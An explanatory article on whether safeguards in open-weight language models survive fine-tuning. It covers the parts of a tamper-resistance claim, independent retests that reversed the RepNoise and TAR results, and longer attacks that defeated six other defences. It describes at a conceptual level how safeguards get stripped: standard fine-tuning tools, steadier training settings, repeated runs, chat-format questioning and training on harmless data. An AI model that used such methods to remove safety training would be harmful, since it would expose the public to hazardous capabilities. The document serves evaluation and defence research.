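# False assurance from fragile tamper-resistance claims in decisions to release AI model weights

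## What is a tamper-resistance claim, and when does it give false assurance?

A tamper-resistance claim is a statement that a safeguard inside an AI model will survive other people's attempts to remove it. Such claims mainly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is an open-weight model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) mentions dozens of proposed defences for the safeguards of such models. Several failed when people other than their inventors tested them. A developer cannot take back published weights, so discovering a failure after release is too late to protect that model.

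### Why the developer's controls stop at the download

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own machines, and users reach it over the internet. The company can add filters (separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers), watch for abuse and ban users. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused its Claude models. It could do so partly because it runs Claude itself.

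Filters, monitoring and recall do not constrain someone who holds a copy of the weights. Whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter too, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable. The developer cannot monitor a copy running on hardware it cannot see. Nor can it recall published weights, which Casper and colleagues illustrate by contrasting two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b because it published the weights, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight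 AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release.

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives tampering, which is any change to a released model's weights or internal workings. The most studied form of tampering is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning undo ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so researchers look for sturdier safeguards. Some papers prefer the word durability; Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if modifying the weights cannot remove it, or if removal becomes significantly harder. Casper and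 colleagues argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at best make this harder. A tamper-resistance claim is therefore a claim about how much effort an attacker needs, even when it isn't worded that way.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to strip a safeguard, and the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. But Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. The difficulty for a typical user is therefore close to irrelevant, and what matters is the fewest resources any attacker needs to succeed.

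### The five parts of a claim

Qi and colleagues compare a properly limited security claim with the rating of a burglary-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use this rating because it includes the limits on tools and time.

A claim about a model needs the same treatment. It should name the safeguard; the threat model, meaning what the attacker is assumed to know, have and do; the attack budget, meaning how much training, data, computing cost or time the attacker gets; the measure of success; and the tester. Here is an invented claim that has all five:

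> We trained our model to lack hazardous biological knowledge. An attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them for up to 1,000 steps does not raise the model's score on WMDP's biology questions above 30%. We ran 20 such attacks ourselves.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test that researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, so 30% is barely better than chance. A step is one update of the model's weights. Each version below leaves out one part.

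| Part left out | What the claim becomes | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | "In our own 20 attacks, up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning the released weights did not lift the model's WMDP biology score above 30%." | The model still refuses dangerous requests after fine-tuning, though nobody tested its refusals. |
| Threat model | "We trained our model to lack hazardous biological knowledge. In our own 20 attacks, of up to 1,000 steps each, its WMDP biology score never passed 30%." | The result covers people who edit the weights directly, without any training. |
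| Attack budget | "We trained our model to lack hazardous biological knowledge. In our own 20 attacks, fine-tuning the released weights did not lift its WMDP biology score above 30%." | No amount of fine-tuning will. |
| Measure | "We trained our model to lack hazardous biological knowledge. In our own 20 attacks, up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning the released weights did not bring that knowledge back." | The model cannot help anyone with a biological weapon. |
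| Tester | "We trained our model to lack hazardous biological knowledge. In 20 attacks, up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning the released weights did not lift its WMDP biology score above 30%." | Somebody who wanted to break the defence tried and failed. |

The budget deserves the most suspicion, because the attacker sets it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, stress that the defender commits to a defence before release, and the attacker then looks at the weights and decides how long to train. They conclude that resistance at one budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. They also recall a check from older work on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems, which doubles the attacker's effort to see whether success rises. The comparison with the safe fails here, because a safe that holds for fifteen minutes is useful if a guard arrives in ten,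 but nobody interrupts a person who is training a model on private hardware. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether suitable training data is harder to get.

WMDP scores can mislead because the questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind rather than the hazardous kind itself. Qi and colleagues add that a model might lose the ability to pick the right letter and still give the answer in free text. A score also means little without an undefended baseline, which is the score of the same model without the defence after the same attack. If the undefended version of the invented model also scores 30% after 1,000 steps, perhaps because it is too small to know much biology, the defence has achieved nothing. Zloczower and colleagues found a similar result in practice. In one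 of their settings, six defended versions of a Llama model ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended version ended at 0.528. The defended scores alone would not have shown that the defences contributed almost nothing.

A retest can also make a defence look worse than it is if it counts attacks that ruin the model. Heavy tampering can damage a model so badly that it agrees to every harmful request but can't usefully help with any of them. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

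How the builders summarise their attacks also matters. The invented claim sets a ceiling for all 20. Suppose that its authors had reported an average instead, and that 18 attacks left the score at 26% while two pushed it to 66%. The average is exactly 30%:

$$\frac{18 \times 26 + 2 \times 66}{20} = 30$$

Two attacks have broken the safeguard completely, but the headline figure has not changed. Qi and colleagues point out that averaging in published work gives little weight to the most effective attack, which a real adversary would choose.

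Readers are most likely to skip the part of a claim that says who ran the test. In a first-party test, the people who built the defence also attack it, while in an independent retest someone else does. A serious tester adds an adaptive attack, which is designed around the particular defence. Builders can do this to their own work, but they have less reason to keep going once the results look good. Even claims that include all five parts are not necessarily comparable with one another. Hossain and colleagues compared the evaluations of four well-known defences and found no harmfulness test that all four had used.

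### From paper to developer to regulator

Even careful researchers sometimes lose a qualification when citing each other, without any bad faith. Casper and colleagues write that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* of adversarial fine-tuning, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred *steps*. Hossain and colleagues, citing them, give both figures in steps. But one step usually uses a batch of examples (eight in the runs by Zloczower and colleagues), so several hundred steps at that rate would use a few thousand examples. This pair of numbers therefore overstates the gap between first-party and outside results, though the gap may well be large.

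Within a defence paper, the abstract is the obvious place for a claim to lose its qualifications. In the abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) say that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards of their method, TAR, even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. This includes the type of attack and its budget but omits other limits. They state later, in the threat model, that they assumed an attacker with limited computing power and left out every other kind of attack, and, in the section on metrics, that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge only by proxy.

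A developer who adopts the invented defence might then write in the model's documentation that it "includes tamper-resistant safeguards against biological misuse". This statement omits the budget, the threat model, the measure and the tester. It also omits which model the researchers tested, which was not one of the five parts because it was taken for granted in the paper. A result for a small research model is weak evidence about a much larger one, and the developer may not have repeated the test.

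The framework by Tse and colleagues, a real document that a developer helped produce, has a mixed record on tamper-resistance claims. It describes a family of methods, including TAR, as aiming to make removal "more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning". Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against hundreds of steps and explicitly excluded attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original training cost. The framework states this much larger aim but omits the tested budget. It does add in the same passage that robust results have so far been hard to achieve, and it warns elsewhere that evaluation methods can mislead reviewers into treating safeguards as more durable than they are.

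*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, calls for safeguards that remain effective even when people distribute a model widely and modify it, but acknowledges that the approaches are early-stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise rates risk-mitigation techniques for open-weight models as immature. If regulators write a rule that adopts this goal but omits the caveat, they will ask developers whether a model has tamper-resistant safeguards, and the developer of the hypothetical model can truthfully answer yes.

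### When confidence becomes false assurance

An exaggerated claim gives false assurance only when someone is more confident in the safeguard than the evidence warrants and would otherwise have decided differently.

The risk zones that Tse and colleagues propose help separate the cases. Models in their green zone pose an acceptable risk even after malicious fine-tuning. A developer who greatly overestimates such a model's tamper resistance is mistaken, but would have released it anyway. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, so a false belief about whether those mitigations will hold once the weights are downloaded can change the decision. A developer can also release a model without false assurance despite knowing that its safeguard may fail. Suppose the developer reads all five parts of a claim, pays for an independent retest, estimates a one-in-four chance of failure,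 and releases the model because the benefits seem worth the risk. If the safeguard then breaks, the developer was not falsely assured, even if the choice seems reckless, because they took the risk knowingly.

False assurance can do harm in three ways. First, it can lead a developer to release a model they would otherwise have withheld or restricted. Second, it can satisfy a rule, so that a regulator or an internal review board raises no objection. Casper and colleagues argue that without common tampering tests, developers may be tempted to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Third, it can lead a developer who would publish the weights anyway to skip another precaution, such as giving vetted researchers early access or filtering hazardous material out of the training data. This third harm is easy to overlook because the release decision is the same. It may also be expensive to correct,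 since filtering has to happen before training, and a developer who relied on a later fix would have to train the model again.

Qi and colleagues warn that flawed evaluations can create a false sense of security that affects policy and deployment decisions. This is plausible, but proving that it happened in a particular case is much harder than proving that a defence failed. It requires knowing what the developer or regulator would have done with better evidence, and organisations rarely publish that.

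### Reversals and scope gaps

When people say that a defence "failed", they may mean a reversal or a scope gap. In a reversal, a retest shows that a defence fails against attacks its authors said it resists. For example, an outside team might fine-tune the invented model for 800 steps and raise its biology score to 60%, which the builders said would not happen. A scope gap is a failure against attacks that the authors never claimed to resist but that a real attacker could use. This would be the case if the team needed 10,000 steps to reach that score, or edited the weights without training at all. The invented claim would still be true as worded, and only people who had read more into it would be wrong.

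Whether a successful attack shows a scope gap or a reversal depends on how the original claim was worded. When Qi and colleagues retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, they kept their attacks within the threat models of the original papers so that a failure would count against the claims. The longer training runs of Zloczower and colleagues are harder to classify. A longer attack exposes a scope gap if the builders stated a budget, but it looks like a reversal if they promised durability and named no budget. In the second case, they can always reply that they never meant attacks of that length. Vague wording therefore makes a claim sound stronger at publication and easier to defend after an attack succeeds.

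A scope gap can do as much damage after release as a reversal, but it is often easier to detect beforehand. A careful reader can find many scope gaps on the day a paper appears by comparing the stated threat model with what a person who holds the weights can do. Finding a reversal usually requires someone to run the attacks again.

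## What happened when two leading defences were retested?

In December 2024 Qi and colleagues retested two well-known defences, RepNoise and TAR, in a paper that later appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They chose these two because both teams had clearly defined their threat models and stated what would count as failure, which is to their credit. Each defence failed in some runs of attacks that its developers had reported it surviving.

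### RepNoise: turning harmful material into noise

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs* that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful material largely intact and that the model just learns not to use them. This would explain why a little fine-tuning brings the harmful behaviour back. Their method, representation noising (RepNoise), is meant to destroy those representations before release. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to removing the information that harmful tasks require.

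The method trains the model to minimise a sum of three terms, given here in simplified notation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{harmless}}$ is the model's prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it small preserves the model's usefulness. The term $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the model's representations of harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it scrambles those representations. The prediction error on harmful text, $\ell_{\text{harmful}}$, has a minus sign, so training increases it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the three terms.

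When Rosati and colleagues left out the noise term, the model somewhat resisted weak attacks but not strong ones, and its weights changed mostly in the last layers. When they kept the noise term but froze the first ten layers, so that the defence could not alter them, the protection disappeared. They concluded that a defence has to alter layers throughout the model to work.

They tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. The attacks fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three levels of intensity. A separate classifier then rated its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model's average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the model with RepNoise ended between 0.08 and 0.13. Qi and colleagues describe this as refusing over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples,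 although an average harmfulness rating is not quite the same as a refusal rate. Scores also stayed at or below 0.14 when the attack used categories of harm that the defenders had left out when training the defence.

On this evidence, Rosati and colleagues called RepNoise the "first effective defence" against harmful fine-tuning for cases where the defender loses all control of the model. But they acknowledged in a footnote to the results that an attacker who searches thoroughly for good training settings can still succeed, and in the limitations section that more data also helps the attacker. A model defended against harmful questions also gained no protection against training to produce toxic text. The paper's title uses the phrase "effectively prevents" and mentions none of these weaknesses. The paper also circulates under a milder title, *Representation Noising: A Defence Mechanism Against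 Harmful Finetuning*.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) mainly protects against the recovery of hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues build it in two stages. The first is unlearning, which is training that removes knowledge a model already has. Like RepNoise, this stage pushes the representations of hazardous text towards random values. On its own, it does little against fine-tuning. In their tests, the average WMDP biology score after attack was 61.6% with the first stage alone and 70.5% with no defence.

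The second stage rehearses the attack. The training program fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the attacked version handles hazardous text. It then goes back to the original weights and adjusts them so that the same attack would have left the attacker worse off. It does this hundreds of times. In symbols, the program looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

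$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when that attack has failed, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many simulated attacks, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the unattacked model remains useful. The two $\lambda$ constants set the balance.

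The definition of "failed" in that formula matters a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, but the error rose sharply in the first steps of an attack and then fell again. They got better results by maximising the attacked model's uncertainty, so that it assigns equal probability to every possible next word. That effect eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

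In the abstract of their paper's first version, they said that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tested the safeguards on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small Meta model, against 28 attacks, most of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000. After attack, the model's biology score averaged 31.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its chemistry and cybersecurity scores averaged 27.6% and 29.5%, compared with 47.8% and 46.4% for the undefended model.

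Two of the 28 attacks broke the defence. Both used a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters and so needs less computing power. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this in the body of the paper and predicted that future work could easily fix the problem. But they assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who has good reason to prefer this kind of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues later reproduced the result and said it could count as a security failure under such a threat model.

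### The same attacks, run again

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had already run one outside test of RepNoise. They fine-tuned several defended models and then tried to extract harmful answers. They succeeded 74.5% of the time with a RepNoise model and 72.5% of the time with a model that had only ordinary refusal training. The two models had different starting points, so the difference between these rates doesn't isolate the effect of RepNoise. With TAR's own version for refusals, they succeeded 63.9% of the time. Because this improvement was small, Qi and colleagues left that version out of their retest and concentrated on hazardous knowledge.

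Qi and colleagues tested the checkpoints (saved weights) that each team had published. They first kept the original code, data and settings and changed only the randomness in training. Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle the training examples, and a different order produces a slightly different model. The RepNoise code had shuffling switched off, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues switched it on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack intensities, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Switching shuffling off again reproduced the original numbers, so they were accurate, but they showed only one result from a wide range.

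TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each. According to the TAR paper, two of these had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. In the retest, the defended model started at about 25%, and the best run of each attack raised it above 60%. These are reversals in the strict sense because the retest used the defenders' own attacks, budget and measure.

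Qi and colleagues next replaced the training programs that both teams had written for the attacks with a widely used standard one. Attacks on both defences became more reliable, and RepNoise now left the model as vulnerable as if it had no defence. The change required no ingenuity. An attacker would probably have started with the standard software, whereas the defenders had tested with their own less effective programs.

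The attack's training settings also affected the result. To find out why some attacks on TAR still failed, Qi and colleagues tracked the model's error during those attacks. It spiked in the first few steps because the first weight updates were enormous, and the researchers suspected that these updates were wrecking the model before it could relearn anything. With settings that steadied the start of training, the spike largely disappeared and the attack consistently recovered most of the biology score.

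This closely resembles the fault that Tamirisa and colleagues had found in their own first attempt, in which the attacker had trouble only in the opening steps. To support a different reading, they show in a revised version of the paper that the model's uncertainty stays near its theoretical maximum for about the first 200 steps of one attack, as they had trained it to do. But the two accounts may describe the same event, since a model broken by huge updates could easily be maximally uncertain too. They also report that whenever TAR keeps hazardous knowledge from returning, the attacked model does badly on ordinary subjects, which they regard as the attacker's problem. If TAR protects a model mainly by making it break under fine-tuning, though, it stops only attackers who don't know how to prevent that.

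The last change was to the question format and involved no tampering. The usual WMDP procedure presents a bare multiple-choice question and checks which letter the model rates most likely. Qi and colleagues asked the first TAR checkpoint the same questions in an ordinary chat format. It replied in sentences, and both human readers and another language model worked out which option it had chosen. Its biology score rose from about 25% to more than 45%. Anyone who asked in the normal way could therefore get much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to have removed. The TAR team released a second checkpoint without this weakness, and all the other TAR results above come from it.

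### Hidden rather than removed

Both teams described their methods as removing information. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if a model has truly lost some knowledge, training it on material that lacks that knowledge cannot bring it back. When they fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, it largely regained its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. When they fine-tuned the TAR model on its "retain set", the ordinary material that the defence was supposed to leave untouched, its biology score largely recovered.

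Rosati and colleagues had offered evidence that RepNoise removes harmful information from a model. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones using only the model's internal representations. The probe did worse on a RepNoise model than on the original, and did no better after an attack. But a simple probe can miss information that a network can still use, and the return of harmful abilities after training on harmless data suggests that this probe missed some.

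For TAR, the argument depends on the retain set being free of hazardous material. It may not be, because the TAR team later found that a different one of their retain sets contained a good deal of what the model was meant to forget. Tamirisa and colleagues also report a contrary result. When they fine-tuned a TAR model on economics, its economics score rose by five percentage points, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Harmless training therefore doesn't always undo the defence. But if it does so under some conditions, it is wrong to say that the hazardous knowledge was "removed", and an attacker can look for those conditions.

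The distinction matters to a developer because an attacker would need time and data to replace knowledge that a model has lost. Knowledge that is merely hard to reach may return with little effort, perhaps by accident when a user adapts the model for a harmless purpose.

### What TAR cost the model

Qi and colleagues also tested the TAR checkpoints before any attack, using a wider set of tests than the original paper did. The table gives some of the results. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and Sorry-Bench measures how often a model answers harmful requests. Perplexity measures how improbable one model's text is under another model, so a high value suggests garbled writing.

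| Test | No defence | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval), % correct | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench), % | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Perplexity of answers to basic biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Tamirisa and colleagues had disclosed the loss of general knowledge and called it a modest trade-off. The loss looks modest on MMLU, the measure they used for the hazardous-knowledge version, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a model can pick the right letter even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. On GSM8K, which requires a worked answer, the second version's score fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. Qi and colleagues found that its outputs were often nonsense, even in response to innocent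 questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also answered more harmful requests than the undefended model did, perhaps because the new training had partly overwritten the old refusal training.

The second version fixed the first one's weakness to chat-style questions but gave far worse answers about ordinary biology. Few developers who wanted to offer a useful model would release either version, so TAR's resistance scores have limited practical relevance even if they are accurate.

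### How single runs and averages mislead

Some simple arithmetic shows how careful researchers can miss failures of this size. The figures that follow are illustrations, not measurements from either defence.

Suppose that an attack succeeds in 30% of runs. Someone who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail and recording the defence as intact. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five independent runs is

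$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 1 - 0.168 = 0.832$$

or about 83%. The attacker can repeat the attack on private hardware, keep the one model that came out well and delete the rest. For that person the relevant figure is 83%, or more with further attempts, while a single-run evaluation will usually report a success rate of zero. Even five runs are not many. An attack that works 45% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about one case out of twenty.

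An average can also hide successful attacks, as it did in the invented claim with 20 attacks. If 26 of 28 attacks left a biology score at 25% and the other two raised it to 60%, the mean would be only 27.5%. If five attacks reached 60% and 23 stayed at 25%, the mean would be 31.25%, almost the same as the 31.3% in the first TAR paper. TAR's individual scores did not follow this neat pattern. The headline average doesn't show which attacks worked, but Tamirisa and colleagues also published the individual scores in a chart that does.

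The mix of attacks also affects the mean. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in TAR's biology tests used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data, with different settings. Two used a kind that takes less compute, which TAR's developers already knew worked. A tester could lower the mean further by adding twenty more variations on an attack that fails, without making the model any safer.

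Repeating each attack helps only if the worst run for the defence is reported. If one run reaches 60% and two stay at 25%, the mean is 36.7%, which looks like a partial success for the defence. In the revised TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times with different shuffling, which is an improvement, but they averaged the results.

### How the defenders responded

Both teams made the retest possible by publishing their checkpoints and code. Qi and colleagues consulted the original teams to confirm that they had reimplemented the methods correctly, and they thank members of both for comments on the manuscript. At the TAR team's request, they used the newer checkpoint for their main results. They also say that both defences may still make attacks harder in some cases and that future versions may do better. Their main complaint is that evaluations can easily mislead, and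 later retests of other defences have added support for it.

The TAR paper was then revised. Its abstract now says "hundreds", as quoted in the previous section, instead of "thousands". The number of attacks went from 28 to 26, and an appendix now reports an average biology score of 35.2% after attack. One figure's caption had said that the safeguard "remains robust" to attacks much longer than those in its training, and now says that it "can be robust" to them.

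In a note on the revision, Tamirisa and colleagues describe two faults in their original work. First, the contaminated retain set had trained the model to keep some of the material it was supposed to forget, which caused the weakness to chat-style questions. Second, the software that shuffled the training data ignored the random seeds the researchers had chosen and used a default instead. As a result, the test attacks presented their examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during TAR's training.

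After correcting this, they saw the same variation between runs that Qi and colleagues had reported. They maintain that the defence holds consistently for 500 steps against nearly all of their attacks, and that results become erratic after that. This is a tenth of the 5,000 steps in the first version, but still far more than the 64 steps of the simulated attacks. The note doesn't explain why the abstract changed from "thousands" to "hundreds", but the new word fits the new results.

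The shuffling fault would have been very hard to find by reading the first paper, because its authors did not know about it. It came to light after outsiders reran the attacks. The remedy for the contaminated data was a new checkpoint, which does not change existing copies of the old one. This matters little for a small research model, but it would matter a great deal if a developer had released a much more capable model in reliance on the first version of TAR.

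## How often, and how fast, have published claims been reversed?

Qi and colleagues published their retest in December 2024, seven months after the RepNoise paper first appeared and four months after the TAR paper did. The failures they found are still the clearest reversals, because the inventors had reported that their defences survived the same attacks. Outsiders have since tested many more defences and broken most of them, but usually with longer or stronger attacks than the inventors had tried, so most of these later failures are scope gaps.

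### The record, defence by defence

The table compares the two reversals with the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested in May 2026. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the interval is given as a range when only the year of the claim is certain.

| Defence | Claim or aim, and date | Outside test and result | Months between | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | May 2024: answers stay mostly harmless after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | December 2024, Qi and colleagues: worst runs almost as harmful as the undefended model | 7 | Reversal |
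| TAR | August 2024: hazardous knowledge stays out of reach for thousands of steps | December 2024, Qi and colleagues: biology score back above 60% | 4 | Reversal |
| Booster | September 2024: the model learns less from harmful examples | May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues: almost as harmful as the undefended model on Llama-3.1 | 20 | Scope gap |
| Vaccine | 2024: refusals survive harmful fine-tuning | May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues: harmfulness on Llama-2 up from 0.013 to 0.393 | 17–28 | Scope gap |
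| VAA | 2025: refusals survive harmful fine-tuning | May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues: held on Zephyr, lost ground on three other models | 5–16 | Scope gap, with an exception |
| SDD | 2025: harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general ability | May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues: almost as harmful as the undefended model on Llama-3.1 | 5–16 | Scope gap |
| CTRAP | 2025: harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general ability | May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues: harmfulness on Zephyr up from 0.028 to 0.521, with a modest loss of ability | 5–16 | Scope gap |
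| SAM-unlearning | 2025: forgotten biology knowledge does not return | May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues: almost as harmful as the undefended model on Llama-3.1, in a version adapted to protect refusals | 5–16 | Neither: the test covered a different safeguard |

Calling the later failures scope gaps is partly a judgement. According to Zloczower and colleagues, inventors generally test against one fixed kind of fine-tuning run with a set amount of data. Some also had in mind companies that fine-tune models for customers and can control the training. The table includes these limits in each claim. Without them, several of these failures would count as reversals.

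The intervals are upper limits, because people who invent a new defence often test older ones for comparison, and their results may include an earlier failure. RepNoise may be an example. Tamirisa and colleagues reported a test of it in a paper that they first released in August 2024 and later revised. If the first version included that result, RepNoise failed an outside test after three months, not seven.

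The number of months before a reversal also depends on when someone chose to retest the claim, so Booster's 20 months do not mean it is five times as strong as TAR. The delay matters mainly to a developer who acts on a new paper. Anyone who had released a model in the autumn of 2024 relying on TAR would have done so before the retest, and before Tamirisa and colleagues published the more modest claim at ICLR in 2025.

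### Thousands claimed, hundreds confirmed

Across the field, according to Casper and colleagues, developers have claimed resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but outsiders have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. Many safety-training and unlearning methods do worse, failing within dozens of steps.

The size of the gap is uncertain because one figure is in steps and the other is in examples. At eight examples per step, 300 steps use 2,400 examples, well below the claimed 10,000, but at 64 per step they use 19,200.

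TAR allows a cleaner comparison because both figures are in fine-tuning steps. Its inventors lowered their claim from 5,000 steps to about 500, which agrees with the general estimate. Casper and colleagues based that estimate on reading the literature, though, not on running a common test on the defences. They add that models tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency under techniques that survive repeated fine-tuning.

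### Four ways of anticipating an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the limit of a few hundred steps is built into the defences, rather than a result of how researchers run their tests. They surveyed fifteen defences, twelve from 2025 or later, and reduced their training objectives to four templates. All four begin with ordinary safety training, which rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and handling harmless ones well. Each then adds something to anticipate the attacker.

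Six of the fifteen, including Vaccine and VAA, prepare the model for small disturbances. The usual form of this template is to look for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{c}(\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the model's weights or internal activity, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the defender considers. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model is both safe and useful, and the maximum picks out the most damaging change in the set. The term $\mathcal{L}_{c}$ is the model's error on ordinary tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. A model that does well on this objective stays safe after any change in $\Delta$ but has no such protection against changes outside it, and an attacker who keeps fine-tuning can keep moving the weights further from where they started.

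RepNoise takes a different approach and scrambles the model's representations of harmful text. This destroys the representations that exist when the defence is applied, but it does not prevent an attacker's training from building usable ones again.

Like TAR, Booster and CTRAP simulate the attack during training. They simulate only one step, while TAR simulates up to 64, and an attacker may take thousands.

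The remaining template, used by SDD and a method called SEAM, links harmful learning to a loss of general ability. SDD, for instance, trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but unrelated text. The intent is that an attacker who tries to undo this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. But because training created the link, further training may weaken it.

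This argument concerns how the defences work and does not prove that any particular one will fail. Defenders can only design against a limited set of attacks, but the protection may extend to others, as TAR's apparently did. Experiments are needed to show how far it extends. The classification is also imprecise in places. Zloczower and colleagues list one method, AntiDote, under small disturbances in their table but discuss it as a form of rehearsal in their text.

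### Six defences under longer training

Zloczower and colleagues investigated this by running an ordinary attack for longer. They built six of the defences into each of four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They then fine-tuned each defended model at three intensities, making 72 runs, on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. They fine-tuned the undefended models in the same way.

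At 21 points in each run, a grading model rated the answers to 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the training material. The researchers measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions. This gave them a curve for each run, whereas most earlier studies had reported results at only one stopping point.

In all 72 runs the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average of 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model, so many of the defences hardly delayed the attack. Llama-2 defended with Vaccine came close to what an attacker would want. At the highest intensity, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its general ability improved from 0.451 to 0.537.

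The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence that the defences failed than it sounds, because it includes any run in which harmfulness rose at all, even by as little as 0.022. It also includes VAA on Zephyr, the one clear exception, where harmfulness never passed 0.069 at any intensity. The 72 runs are not independent either, since they come from 24 defended models, each attacked three times with the same data. It is more informative to compare the defended models with undefended ones. All six defences ended almost level with the undefended model only on Llama-3.1 at the highest intensity.

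VAA succeeded on Zephyr, but it reduced the model's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, and the most intense attack reduced it further to 0.378. On Qwen3 at the same intensity, the defended model's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. That is roughly the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the attacker would have gained little. As with TAR, it is hard to tell whether the defence protected the model or just damaged it.

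CTRAP is supposed to ruin a model only if someone attacks it. On Zephyr, at the highest intensity, general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501 while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. The loss of general ability is real, but most attackers would probably accept it.

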